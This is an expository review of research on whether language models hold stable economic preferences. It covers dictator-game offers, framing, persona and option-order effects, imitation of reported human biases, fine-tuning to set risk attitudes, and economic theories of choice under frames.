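The first term is what the model keeps. G is the weight on having more than the other player, and E is the weight on having less. If the model is keeping more than half and gives away one more dollar, it loses that dollar but shrinks the gap between the players by two dollars, which is worth 2G. Giving is therefore worthwhile if G is above 0.5, but only until the split is even.

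The estimates of G, converted from the logarithms in the paper, are about 1.5 for Microsoft's Phi 4, 1.8 for Mistral v0.3, 2.6 for Llama 4 Scout and 3.7 for OLMo 2, but only 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. Cook and colleagues estimate G for people at about 0.42. A person with that value would give nothing, so the 28% must come from wide differences between people or from noise. Most of the models have estimates well above the threshold for giving.

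The models' explanations suggest that a taste for equality only partly accounts for their offers. Phi 4 justified offering 40% by saying that such offers are commonly accepted. That would be a good reason in the better-known ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves both players with nothing, but in this game Phi 4 would have been richer if the other player had said no. Gemma 3 made the same mistake but reached the opposite answer, writing that it was betting on the other player accepting something instead of nothing. G therefore partly reflects which famous experiment a model took the question for.

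### The same game in other words

Cook and colleagues described the game in three ways. The prompt asked the model to advise Player A, described the game in the third person and asked the model to play Player A, or addressed the model directly as a player. The table gives the share offered, estimated from the paper's regressions.

| Model | Advises Player A | Plays A, third person | Plays, first person |
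|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Low offers in the first column are defensible because an adviser works for the client, and the client does best by giving nothing. Llama 4 Scout's move from 1% to 45% can therefore be a sensible response to a change of role. The difference between the other two columns is harder to justify, since the model is Player A in both. Mistral Small 3.1 offers nearly three times as much in the third person as in the first. The first-person prompt that the paper prints does differ in making the other player the user, who will receive whatever the model offers. If that mattered, a model trained to please its users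 would probably become more generous, but both Mistral models offered less in the first person.

The researchers then disguised the dictator game as a currency trade. A trader holds a position worth $100,000 and may offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer declines, the trader sells at the full price. The payoffs are the same as in the dictator game, with the discount replacing the gift. Both Llama 4 models now offered no discount, and the other models' offers generally moved toward zero as the disguises became more anonymous and abstract. The models' written reasoning indicates that the disguise worked partly by keeping them from recalling the academic literature.

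The disguised game shows that a model's G from the plain game will not predict its behaviour in a business setting, but it does not show what the model really prefers. The two prompts offer the same payoffs but imply different things about the people involved, so by McKenzie and colleagues' standard a chooser may treat them differently. Nobody expects a trader to give money to a bank, and most people who share in the laboratory would not do so on a trading floor.

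### Sixty characters and one adjective

Personas had little effect compared with these changes of setting. Cook and colleagues drew 60 fictional Americans from a public dataset, each with an age, occupation, home town and short character sketch, and collected about 25,000 offers per model. The assigned persona explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but only 1% to 6% for the six other models compared. Changing the models' internal activations shifted offers more reliably, though that is a different kind of intervention.

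Gemma 3 offered nothing without a persona but usually offered something when assigned one. It offered less when the character had a background in business, education or science and engineering. Its offers also differed by 18.5 percentage points depending on whether the same character description appeared in the system message, where developers put standing instructions, or in the user's message. A researcher using Gemma 3 to simulate these people would have to choose between the two sets of offers without being able to check with the people themselves, because the characters are invented.

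Whether it is good that the other models' offers barely change with the persona depends again on the use. None of the personas mentions generosity, so an assistant should give the same answer for an accountant and a secretary, but a simulated population in which everybody offers half is useless. The written explanations can hide this lack of variation because they do follow the persona. Mistral Small 3.1, as an accountant called Kathleen, offered 45%, close to the usual half, and explained that as an experienced accountant it valued fairness and balance.

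Results from two other designs are easier to interpret. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models to divide $100, using prompts that differ only in whether they describe the model as a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The word is clearly an instruction, so a model that gave the same amount under both prompts would be failing to follow it, and the prompts contain no biographical details that could confound the comparison. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) gives models political and demographic profiles and measures how much more they give to a member of their own party than to a member of the rival one. Earlier experiments found that people favour their own side, even at a cost to themselves. Comparing the models' gap with the human one is a fairer test than comparing average gifts,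 because a model's habit of offering half to everybody raises both gifts equally and does not affect the gap.

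## Where the sensitivity comes from and what reduces it

A model that gives away more money when the prompt calls it generous is following an instruction. But nobody instructs a model to favour the first option in a list, so that tendency must come from how its developer built or trained it. It could come from the design of the network, the layout of the training examples, imitation of human behaviour described in the training text, or the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

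### Habits about places and letters

In the usual network design, each token can draw only on the tokens before it (causal masking), and each layer passes on its input along with its output (residual connections). *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites proofs that these two features make the deeper layers favour the start of the prompt. This may give the first option an advantage, but it cannot explain all of the option-order bias. The open-weight models Buchanan and Foster tested share this design, yet Gemma 4 (31B) favoured the second option, and the position Qwen 3 (8B) favoured changed from one set of portfolios to another.

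If the training examples put the right answer in one position more often than in others, a model can improve its score by learning to prefer that position. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of order effects in a model that only picks from lists, quotes the documentation of a training program that keeps options in their original order unless the user turns on shuffling. The documentation warns that a model can learn a position bias from this. A model could learn to prefer certain option letters in the same way.

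People also favour early items in a list they read and late items in a list they hear, according to survey research cited in *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values. Models might have learned the preference for early items from people, but *GYROval* warns that the survey findings do not carry over directly to models.

### Copying what people are said to prefer

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested whether models imitate people's preferences by telling them what people prefer and then asking for their own choices. They used GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 (72B), both now old, and ran 100 separate sessions per model for each version of the prompt. In the first experiment, they told the models about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one. They added that people treat the currencies differently and gave examples, such as people preferring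 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas. They swapped the two currencies in half of the sessions.

The model then compared a lottery with six sure payments. The lottery paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances, so it was always worth 10 units. The sure payments were 10, 8 or 5 units of either currency. Choosing 10 sure Tenits therefore gives up no value, choosing 8 gives up a fifth, and choosing 5 gives up half.

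At 10 units, the model followed the reported preference in 37.5% of sessions, taking the sure payment only in the currency that people liked. At 5 units, where copying the preference cost more, it still did so in 17.0%.

Even a model that shared people's taste would have little reason to take the smaller payments. If a Tenit is worth *t* Tanas, the lottery is worth 5*t* + 5 Tanas on average and 8 sure Tenits are worth 8*t*, which is more only if *t* is above 1.67. The examples in the prompt imply only that *t* is above 1.09. Five sure Tenits are worth 5*t*, which is less than the lottery for any value of *t*, so only a chooser who disliked risk and thought Tanas nearly worthless would take them.

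Yechiam and Tarabeih accept that people's preference might hint at an unstated advantage of Tenits. Their second experiment therefore swapped the amounts, so that people in the examples preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Someone who valued the currencies equally would make the same choice, so these examples are not evidence of a preference for Tenits. The effect was still about as large, and GPT-4o inferred a human preference for Tenits in every session. This inference is less illogical than Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest, because the prompt still included the statement that people treat the two currencies differently. A reader who believed it would take the examples as illustrations of that difference.

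The next experiment tested loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The models read about people who could accept or reject coin tosses that paid $6 on one side and cost between $2 and $7 on the other. In one version most people rejected the toss with a $5 loss, and in the other most accepted even the toss with a $6 loss. The models then faced the same tosses. Qwen weighed losses 1.74 times as heavily as gains after reading about the cautious people and 0.93 times as heavily after reading about the bold ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were about 1.24 and 1.07. Telling the models there were 10,583 participants rather than 43 made almost no difference.

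Finally, the models read abstracts of real reviews of loss aversion. One review estimates that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, and another puts the figure at 1.07. GPT-4o weighed losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains after reading the abstract with the high estimate, 1.04 times after the one with the low estimate, and 1.09 times with no abstract. Qwen's figure moved only between 1.17 and 1.05. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that a paper can spread a bias to models even while calling it a bias. This is their weakest evidence, because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that chose like the people in the abstract may just have been following that instruction.

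In all of these experiments, the prompt described the human behaviour, and models readily copied it in their own choices. This helps explain why the label "best-selling" in a product description affects their choices so strongly. Descriptions of human behaviour in training data may have the same effect, but that remains a conjecture because none of the experiments examined training data.

GPT-4o copied less when it had to answer for all the coin tosses at once. The reported behaviour then affected only its choice on the toss with equal gain and loss, where copying costs nothing.

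### What later training changes

Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining) and then train it on example requests with good answers (instruction tuning). *Instructed to Bias* (2023) reported that instruction-tuned models show human-like biases, but did not establish whether the biases came from the instruction data or were already present after pretraining.

To separate the effects of pretraining and instruction data, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and on each other's. They trained each combination three times and scored the resulting models on 32 biases, including loss aversion and the framing effect. The scores grouped mainly by pretrained model, not by instruction data. For example, after their original instruction tuning, T5 overvalued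 sure outcomes and OLMo undervalued them, and most of the retrained models kept that direction even when the data were swapped.

The models fit their groups only weakly. On a scale of fit from −1 to 1, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. OLMo and T5 also differ in network design, so the experiment does not show whether the pretraining text or the design matters more. Two older Llama and Mistral models gave the same pattern.

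Later training can still greatly change a model's attitude to risk. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) compared a base model with versions trained to be harmless, helpful and honest. When told to be risk-loving, the base model invested 6.16 on average at the lowest stakes, while the version trained on all three goals invested 0.99. That is far less than the 5.52 the base model invested when told to be risk-averse.

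Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared six small open-weight models. They gave each model cautious, neutral and aggressive prompts and had it answer a 13-question survey that financial planners use, on which higher scores mean more appetite for risk. They also collected choices between lotteries, fitted many kinds of utility function to them, and counted how often the best one predicted new choices, which guessing would do half of the time.

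| Model | Training | Cautious prompt | Neutral prompt | Aggressive prompt | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | base | 21.4 | 27.8 | 31.2 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) Instruct | instruction-tuned | 14.7 | 25.6 | 42.2 | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | base | 17.9 | 26.9 | 38.2 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) Instruct | instruction-tuned | 15.9 | 22.7 | 44.6 | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math (7B) | further trained on mathematics | 25.0 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 74% |
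| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (8B) | further trained to reason | 21.5 | 24.9 | 31.4 | 60% |

Instruction tuning made the models respond more strongly to the prompt and made their lottery choices more orderly. With a neutral prompt, all six scored in the middle band of the survey, so the survey alone would not have shown the differences in the last column.

The poor fit of the last two models is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues describe them as aligned with human feedback, but one specialises in mathematics and the other learned from a reasoning model. Wang and colleagues also limited every answer to 50 tokens, which leaves a reasoning model almost no room to reason. The second model's disorderly choices may reflect that limit more than its training.

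### Training a model to take more or less risk

In the same study, Wang and colleagues tried to give models a chosen attitude to risk. They picked six target utility functions, from strongly risk-averse to strongly risk-seeking, and used each to label thousands of lottery pairs with the option it favoured. Putting more of these labelled examples in the prompt, up to 40, did not raise accuracy on new pairs.

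Changing the model's weights worked much better. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to output the target's choice. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead raises the probability of the target's choice relative to the rejected option, using the model before fine-tuning as its reference point. DPO matched the target more often than supervised fine-tuning in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target. For Llama 3.1 (8B) Instruct and the most risk-averse target, supervised fine-tuning matched the target's choice 68% of the time and DPO 91%. The target function would have scored 99% rather than 100% because its choices include some randomness.

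The training carried over only partly to other tasks. With four lotteries to choose from instead of two, the DPO models matched their targets 71% to 94% of the time. On a questionnaire, the training shifted answers about financial risks but had little effect on those about health, ethics, recreation or social life.

The financial planners' survey shows a similar limit. The most risk-seeking target values a prize by its sixth power, so a model that matched it would take a 5% chance of $100,000 over $1,000 in cash and should score near the top. Llama 3.1 (8B) Instruct's score rose only from 25.6 to 28.9 after training towards this target, whereas a prompt to act like an aggressive trader had raised the untrained model's score to 42.2. Fine-tuning set the model's risk preference accurately for the kind of question in the training data. The prompt caused a larger change on the survey, but didn't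 control its size. These results don't show whether the trained model ignores option order, because the tests scored only agreement with the target.

### Penalties for order and menu effects

Buchanan and Foster trained for both. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) towards one of two values of the risk-aversion parameter β, 0.0001 (almost indifferent to risk) and 0.0045. In simplified form, the main terms of the quantity that the training minimises are

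$$\rho(g-\kappa\,\Delta U)+0.10\,\rho(g_0)+0.20\,\rho(g+g')+0.05\,\rho(\bar g_3-\kappa\,\Delta U)+0.15\,\rho(\bar g_3-g)$$

The function ρ turns an error into a penalty, which is half the square of a small error and grows in a straight line for errors above 1. Each term covers one requirement:

- *g* is the logit gap between A and B, and ΔU is the difference in utility under the target β. The leading term teaches the model the chosen attitude to risk.
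- *g*₀ is the gap between two identical portfolios, which should be zero.
- *g*′ is the gap after the two portfolios trade places. In the earlier notation the gaps are α + D and α − D, so their sum is 2α and the term penalises position bias alone.
- *ḡ*₃ is the gap between the same two portfolios after a third, worse than both, joins them, averaged over all six arrangements. One term ties it to the target and the other to the model's own two-option gap, which is independence of irrelevant alternatives.

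Smaller terms discourage circular rankings, sudden jumps and answers other than the option labels.

For the earlier pair of portfolios, with returns of 8% and 10%, a β of 0.0001 makes the riskier one worth about 1.96 points more. Since κ is 1 for this model, it should choose the riskier portfolio 88% of the time at temperature 1, whichever portfolio is listed first.

The table compares the untrained model with versions trained with and without the penalties for order and menu effects. Order symmetry is 1 when the model splits its probability evenly between identical portfolios. The last column converts the dominated-option index into approximate points of annual return, as before.

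| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Order symmetry | Dominated-option index | Shift from adding a bad option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.84 | 0.92 | 4.2 points |
| β = 0.0045, no penalties | 0.997 | 0.59 | 1.3 points |
| β = 0.0045, penalties | 0.987 | 0.80 | 0.6 points |
| β = 0.0001, no penalties | 0.61 | 0.36 | 2.1 points |
| β = 0.0001, penalties | 0.994 | 0.95 | 0.1 points |

Training the β = 0.0045 model cut the disturbance caused by a bad third option from 4.2 to 0.6 points of return. The model still scores worse than the untrained model on the index, but the index gives overly good scores to models that barely respond to value.

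The β = 0.0001 run also used more training data, five passes through it instead of two, and a larger target for κ, so the penalties do not account for all of its gains. But the penalties also increased circular rankings in the β = 0.0045 model, from almost none to 5 of 120 sets of three portfolios.

On portfolio pairs not seen in training, the models' estimates (0.000087 and 0.004560) missed their targets by too little to matter to an investor. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the standard errors they report (0.000003 and 0.000017) put both just outside.

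The larger limit is that every test used the same kind of portfolio menu and a one-token answer. None of the training penalties addressed wording, and Buchanan and Foster report no results for the trained models under their two alternative prompts, although rewording had changed the untrained model's β by a factor of 60. The experiment shows that training can nearly remove order effects within one task, but not whether the new attitude would persist if the prompt were reworded or the choice were between insurance policies.

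### Rewarding the same answer in every order

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, trained Llama 3.1 (8B) and Qwen 3 (8B and 32B) to be consistent in other choice tasks, namely four-option exam questions and judgments of which of two replies is better. During training, the model answers each question several times under several option orders. An answer earns 1 point if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, and it earns or loses another point depending on whether it agrees with the answers under the other orders. The training then compares each answer's reward with the average over all orders of that question.

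On one test of judging replies, the Llama model picked the same reply in both orders 25% of the time before training and 88% of the time after training with the new method. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which treats each order as a separate question, reached 81%, so most of the gain came from practice at the task. Qwen 3 (32B) started at 83% and reached 91% with ordinary training and 92% with the new method.

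The trained models learned to ignore the specific change they had practised, in which an option's letter and position always changed together. On another test, the trained Llama model kept its choice 87% of the time when both changed, but only 63% when Zheng and colleagues changed the letters alone and 67% when they changed the order alone.

This method also needs correct answers, and a choice between two reasonable portfolios has none. Rewarding consistency alone would reward a model that always picks the riskier fund as much as one that always picks the safer fund. Someone has to specify the preference first, as Buchanan and Foster did.

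Some developers instead design the model to remove the order effect. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) describes models that start every option at the same position number and let an option's tokens draw only on the shared question and that option's own text. This design eliminated all answer changes in the order test of one such model, Von 1.2. It should also keep the odds between two options the same when a third is added, as separate scoring did for Kev-4B. However, the model cannot compare options directly, which is why Jev chose the right label less often when it judged each one separately.

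### Asking in both orders

Users of a closed model cannot retrain it or change its design. Telling shopping models to ignore position barely helped, and asking small models to reason first made order matter more. *GYROval* concludes that for models that return only text, the only workable remedy is to repeat the question with the options rearranged. Removing the letters that label the options lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on one multiple-choice exam and 7.0 on another, so it is not a substitute for rearranging them.

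With two options and access to probabilities, the user can average one portfolio's log-odds over the two orders, as the portfolio study did. With answers alone, a model near temperature zero will either pick the same portfolio in both orders, which shows a consistent preference, or pick the same slot in both orders, which averages to a tie because each portfolio is chosen once. Buchanan and Foster's open-weight models would have produced such a tie in about one in seven real trade-offs.

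The user then has to decide how to handle a tie. Tossing a coin treats both options equally but ignores any weak preference. Sampling many answers at temperature 1 can recover that preference, but in the Qwen 3 (14B) example, where the preference was 0.355 logits and the position effect 1.38, it would take about 100 answers in each order to put the estimate two standard errors from zero. An adviser could also report the contradiction as a finding and tell the client that the model has no clear preference between the two funds.

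Longer lists need many more prompts to cover every order, since four options have 24 orders and eight have 40,320. A common shortcut is to rotate the list, so that four prompts put each of four options in every position once. Rotation mostly keeps the same options next to each other, so Zheng and colleagues added the reversed list to their training.

A method that takes less computation estimates the model's general bias toward each letter from a few shuffled questions and subtracts it from later answers. For the untrained Llama model in the reply-judging test, this raised agreement between the two orders only from 25% to 46%. The portfolio study also showed that one correction cannot fit every prompt.

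A model can give the same answer in both orders and still be wrong. *Bits or permutations?* cites evidence that averaging answers from an order and its reverse mainly reduces how often the answer changes, partly because the model settles on the same wrong option. Only whoever writes the prompt can use this remedy, and an assistant that accepts the first proposal to arrive never sees the offers in another order. Reordering also does not correct for differences in wording, such as "200 people are saved" versus "400 people will die".

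## Bounded rationality or no preference at all

Averaging over option orders helps a client only if the model still has a preference once the order effect is gone. Researchers disagree about whether it does. Some think models are boundedly rational in the way people are, using shortcuts that usually work but fail in predictable ways. Others think that when an answer follows an option's label or position, there is no preference to measure. An intermediate view is that models have fairly settled preferences, which the prompt distorts in a regular way that an experimenter can estimate and remove.

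### People change their answers too

The comparison with people draws on half a century of experiments. The casino gamblers who chose the likely win but put a higher price on the long shot were in a study by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. They argued that the two questions prompt different shortcuts. When people choose, they look mainly at the chance of winning. When they set a price, they start from the amount they could win, which was 79 chips for the long shot, and don't lower it enough. Slovic later argued that people often have no existing preference to report and construct one from whatever the question makes prominent.

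In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known framing problem, a disease threatens 600 people. 72% of participants chose the safe programme when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 22% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die. Four of the six language models given similar scenarios showed a gap in the same direction that was wider than this 50-point difference.

People reverse their choices over money in the same way. In one problem, you receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the other, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both problems, you end up with either a sure $1,500 or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first problem and gamble in the second.

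In 2003, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found a more orderly kind of inconsistency, which they called coherent arbitrariness. They asked people whether they would buy a product for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay for it. People with higher digits named higher prices, but they still priced better versions of a product above worse ones. This description fits well the models that scored near 1 on the CCEI in every answer format but chose differently from one format to the next.

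*From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) discusses experiments in which people cooperated at different rates depending on whether the same game was called a "community game" or a "stock market game". The name may have changed what players expected of each other, which would make their response reasonable. The Llama 4 models may have made a similar inference when the dictator game was presented as a currency trade.

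All this makes it hard to argue that sensitivity to wording rules out having preferences, since the same argument would imply that people have none. But models and people may be sensitive for different reasons. People use shortcuts because their attention and memory are limited, while a model can produce the same pattern by imitation, as it did when the prompt told it what people prefer. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to change the problem and check whether the model's answers change as people's do.

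### When an answer expresses nothing

A response that ignores the options cannot be a preference. Llama 3.1 (8B) nearly always recommended whichever of two products came first, and the first product was a different one each time, so it would be odd to call this a taste for that product. A preference here requires at least that two labels for the same alternative get the same probability, which Buchanan and Foster call reflexivity. Most of the models they tested fell far short of this requirement.

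The most direct challenge to the idea of stable preferences comes from research on cultural values. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. When they reversed the answer scale, or asked for the answer's number instead of its text, the average shift on a scale from 0 to 1 often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries in the survey. This comparison makes the shifts look larger than they are, because national averages usually differ much less than individuals do, but it is the right one for testing a claim that a model answers like a Brazilian or a Japanese respondent.

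In a second experiment, the models rated pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for a rationale before the rating significantly changed the ratings on three of the six value dimensions. This is weaker evidence, because a model that reasons first may notice things it would otherwise miss.

The third experiment challenges *Utility Engineering*, which reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. That study forced the model to answer A or B. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in eleven countries on a four-point scale without a midpoint and on a five-point scale with one. Its answers on the four-point scale produced a hierarchy of countries, but on the five-point scale it chose "no preference" in every comparison.

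The result shows that the forced question created at least the appearance of a strong preference. It doesn't show that GPT-4o has no lean, because someone with a slight lean may also answer "no preference" when the form allows it. GPT-4o may also have learned in training that lives count equally and have said so whenever it could. The two studies also measured different things, since Khan and colleagues averaged ratings for each country and did not estimate how many lives GPT-4o would trade. A better test would keep the neutral option and vary the number of lives. Someone who values lives equally should have no preference between saving one life in one country and one in another, but should clearly prefer saving ten lives over one.

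Khan and colleagues conclude that models' answers are mostly "constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms". Slovic said something close to this about people, but he did not mean that their answers are random. The disagreement is therefore partly about how orderly constructed answers must be to count as preferences.

### A real preference under a distortion

*Utility Engineering* makes the strongest case that models have preferences. The study asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. It presented each pair in both orders and usually ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1. It then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome's utility varies around an average.

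The largest models gave circular rankings for fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected if they chose between each pair at random. The fitted utilities also predicted choices that were not used in the fit, and did so better for more capable models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

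Models' internal activations also provide evidence. In an essay on revealed preference, Rubinstein and Salant distinguish choices from mental preferences, which are attitudes a person can hold without facing an actual choice. Researchers cannot inspect these preferences directly in people, but they can examine the activations of open-weight models. *Utility Engineering* reports that, in larger models, simple predictors trained on the activations for each outcome predicted choices nearly as well as utilities fitted to the choices themselves. These larger models therefore carry information about an outcome's rank before they compare it with anything.

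The study's robustness tests are less convincing. It translated the questions into six languages, added typing errors, changed the labels, reworded the request and placed the questions after long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across all these versions, and far more than random rankings did. But random rankings are a weak baseline when the outcomes range from trivial gifts to saving a child from a terminal illness, because their ranking stays roughly the same even if many close comparisons flip. The study had also already removed the order effect by averaging over both orders. The rewording consisted of changes like "Which option do you prefer?" to "Which of these choices would you select?", and no version turned gains into losses.

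The study interprets order effects as indifference. For example, when GPT-4o chose between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. So GPT-4o does compare the two, and option order matters only for sums in between.

GPT-4o may not be indifferent in between. Someone exactly indifferent between a car and $3,000 must prefer $3,100 to the car. If GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders at $3,100 and at $5,000, indifference could not explain this, because GPT-4o would have to value $3,000 and $5,000 equally. It would then have either an imprecise value for the car, like the hat worth between $10 and $20, or a position bias that outweighs a definite preference. The example gives only the three sums, so it does not show which explanation is right.

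Removing a distortion also requires knowing how it combines with the preference. The portfolio study assumed that position adds a fixed amount to the logit gap. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) uses a different formula, in which each option is chosen in proportion to its weight and emphasising an option adds to that weight. If fund X has a weight of 3 and fund Y a weight of 2, X is chosen 60% of the time without emphasis. If highlighting Y adds 2 to its weight, Y is chosen 4 times out of 7. An experimenter who wants to measure the underlying preference can remove the highlighting.

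One fund has to come first, so researchers cannot remove the order. Suppose X has a weight of 3 and Y a weight of 2, so that X's true share is 60%. If being first adds 2 to a fund's weight, the odds for X are 5 to 2 when X is first and 3 to 4 when Y is. Averaging the log-odds, as in the portfolio study, gives X a share of 58%. If being first adds 20, the same correction gives 56%. The correction therefore identifies the right favourite but understates how strongly the chooser prefers it. A researcher can find out which formula fits a model by checking whether the estimated position term stays the same as the options become more unequal.

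### Rankings that hold under every frame

Economists can describe people's choices without settling what explains them. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, write a choice problem as a set of options A together with a frame f. A frame is anything observable that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, such as the order of candidates on a ballot or a website's preselected option. One option ranks above another if the chooser chooses it over the other in every frame.

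Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, use a slightly stricter rule. In simplified notation,

$$x\,P^{*}\,y \quad \text{if, in every menu containing } x \text{ and } y \text{ and under every frame, the chooser never takes } y$$

The ranking is partial, because many pairs of options will fail the condition in both directions. Its advantage is that it can never be circular. If x ranked above y, y above z and z above x, a chooser offered all three could not take any of them. Taking y would mean taking it when x was available, which the ranking rules out, and the same reasoning applies to x and z. Since the chooser has to take something, the ranking cannot contain such a circle.

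This also applies to the professor who preferred contract A to B, B to C and C to A. If he takes A when offered all three, A is no longer unambiguously worse than C, leaving only the rankings of A above B and B above C. The argument depends on the three-way choice, so an experimenter who asks a model only about pairs can still find circular preferences.

An invented example with three funds shows how much the rule preserves. A model near temperature zero gives the funds the following logits, which depend on whether the prompt uses full sentences or a compact list. Being listed first adds 1 to a fund's logit.

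| Fund | Full sentences | Compact list |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Shares | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Property | 0.5 | 2.5 |

With full sentences, bonds beat shares even when shares come first, by 3 to 2. Property beats shares by 1.5 to 1 when it comes first and loses by 2 to 0.5 when it comes second. Doing the same for every pair gives:

| Choice | Full sentences | Compact list | Ranking under both |
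|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds or shares | Bonds | Bonds | Bonds above shares |
| Bonds or property | Bonds | Whichever comes first | None |
| Shares or property | Whichever comes first | Property | None |

Listing all three funds together does not change the last column, because the model never chooses shares when bonds are available. Only one of the three comparisons remains, so a client who follows this ranking learns not to buy shares when bonds are on offer, but learns nothing about property.

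The two unranked pairs do not mean that the model is indifferent. If it were indifferent between bonds and property, and between property and shares, it would also have to be indifferent between bonds and shares, and it isn't. Averaging the values over both wordings gives a full ranking, with bonds first at 3, property second at 1.5 and shares last at 1. But averaging over the full sentences alone puts shares ahead of property, so the order of the last two depends on which wordings the experimenter includes.

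Salant and Rubinstein warn against reading too much into such rankings, because they mix the chooser's preferences with the procedure for choosing. One of their examples is a chooser who takes the first good-enough option on a list. If the standard is a return of 7%, and the list has one fund at 8% and another at 12%, the chooser takes whichever comes first. The two funds therefore rank as equal, although the chooser may value 12% more highly. A model that behaved like this would look indifferent in the swap test of *Utility Engineering*, and its client would earn 4 percentage points less a year whenever the worse fund came first.

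In another example, the chooser multiplies each option's value by the number of advertisements for it. Any option can win with enough advertising, so no option ranks above any other. A model's options would also have no ranking if the experimenter accepted every possible prompt as a frame, since a prompt can include an instruction to choose shares. Any ranking therefore depends on which prompts the experimenter first decides to count as frames.

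To separate what is chosen from the frame, Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would stay the same if another person made the choice. A car's colour stays the same whoever picks it, so it belongs to the car, while the time and manner of choosing change with the chooser, so they belong to the frame. This test works well for a model that chooses on a client's behalf, because the client will own the fund and never see the prompt. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* objects that frames can affect a person's welfare as well as their choice. That may well be true of someone who experiences the frame, such as a patient who hears a treatment described in terms of deaths, but it hardly applies to the order of funds in a prompt that only a model reads.

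Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other ranking that never overrules a choice ranks fewer options than theirs. Their rule therefore extracts as much as possible without judging which answers are mistakes. People who think a model's preference is real but distorted will want to extract more, and they have to justify the correction they use.

### Which human biases models share

If models are boundedly rational like people, they should make the same mistakes. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models released between 2022 and 2024 sixteen classic questions from psychology, 100 times each. Six questions test preferences, including the pair of problems about $1,000 and $2,000. The other ten test beliefs, such as whether a coin that has landed heads several times is due for tails. The table shows how many questions the four largest models mostly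 answered as people typically do, and how many they mostly answered rationally.

| Model | Preference questions, human answer (of 6) | Belief questions, rational answer (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 3 | 5 |

The newer large models were 41 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to answer the belief questions rationally. However, they were 23 points less likely to answer the preference questions rationally and 27 points more likely to give the human answer to those questions. Large models also answered the preference questions less rationally than smaller models of the same generation. They gave the human answer more often too, but that difference was not statistically significant.

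This fits poorly with the idea that models share people's mental limits. A model with more capacity should make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but only the mistakes about beliefs became rarer. Bini and colleagues suspect the cause is training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people like. They did not test this, and the cross-training experiment with OLMo and T5 suggested that such biases come mainly from pretraining. In either case, the model would have learned the preference from people instead of developing it through the mental shortcuts people use.

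The study's scoring also blurs the comparison. In the problems about $1,000 and $2,000, the sure amount is always option B, and the rational answer is B both times. Llama 3 (70B) gave that answer in all 100 runs, but so would a model that always picks B. The human pattern is B and then A, which a model that always picks the same position can't produce, so the human-like answers are better evidence than the rational ones. A model that gambled both times would be consistent, but the study would count it as neither human nor rational. The study ran a single wording of each prompt 100 times, so its significance tests don't show whether the results hold for other wordings. The models may also have recognised the famous questions.

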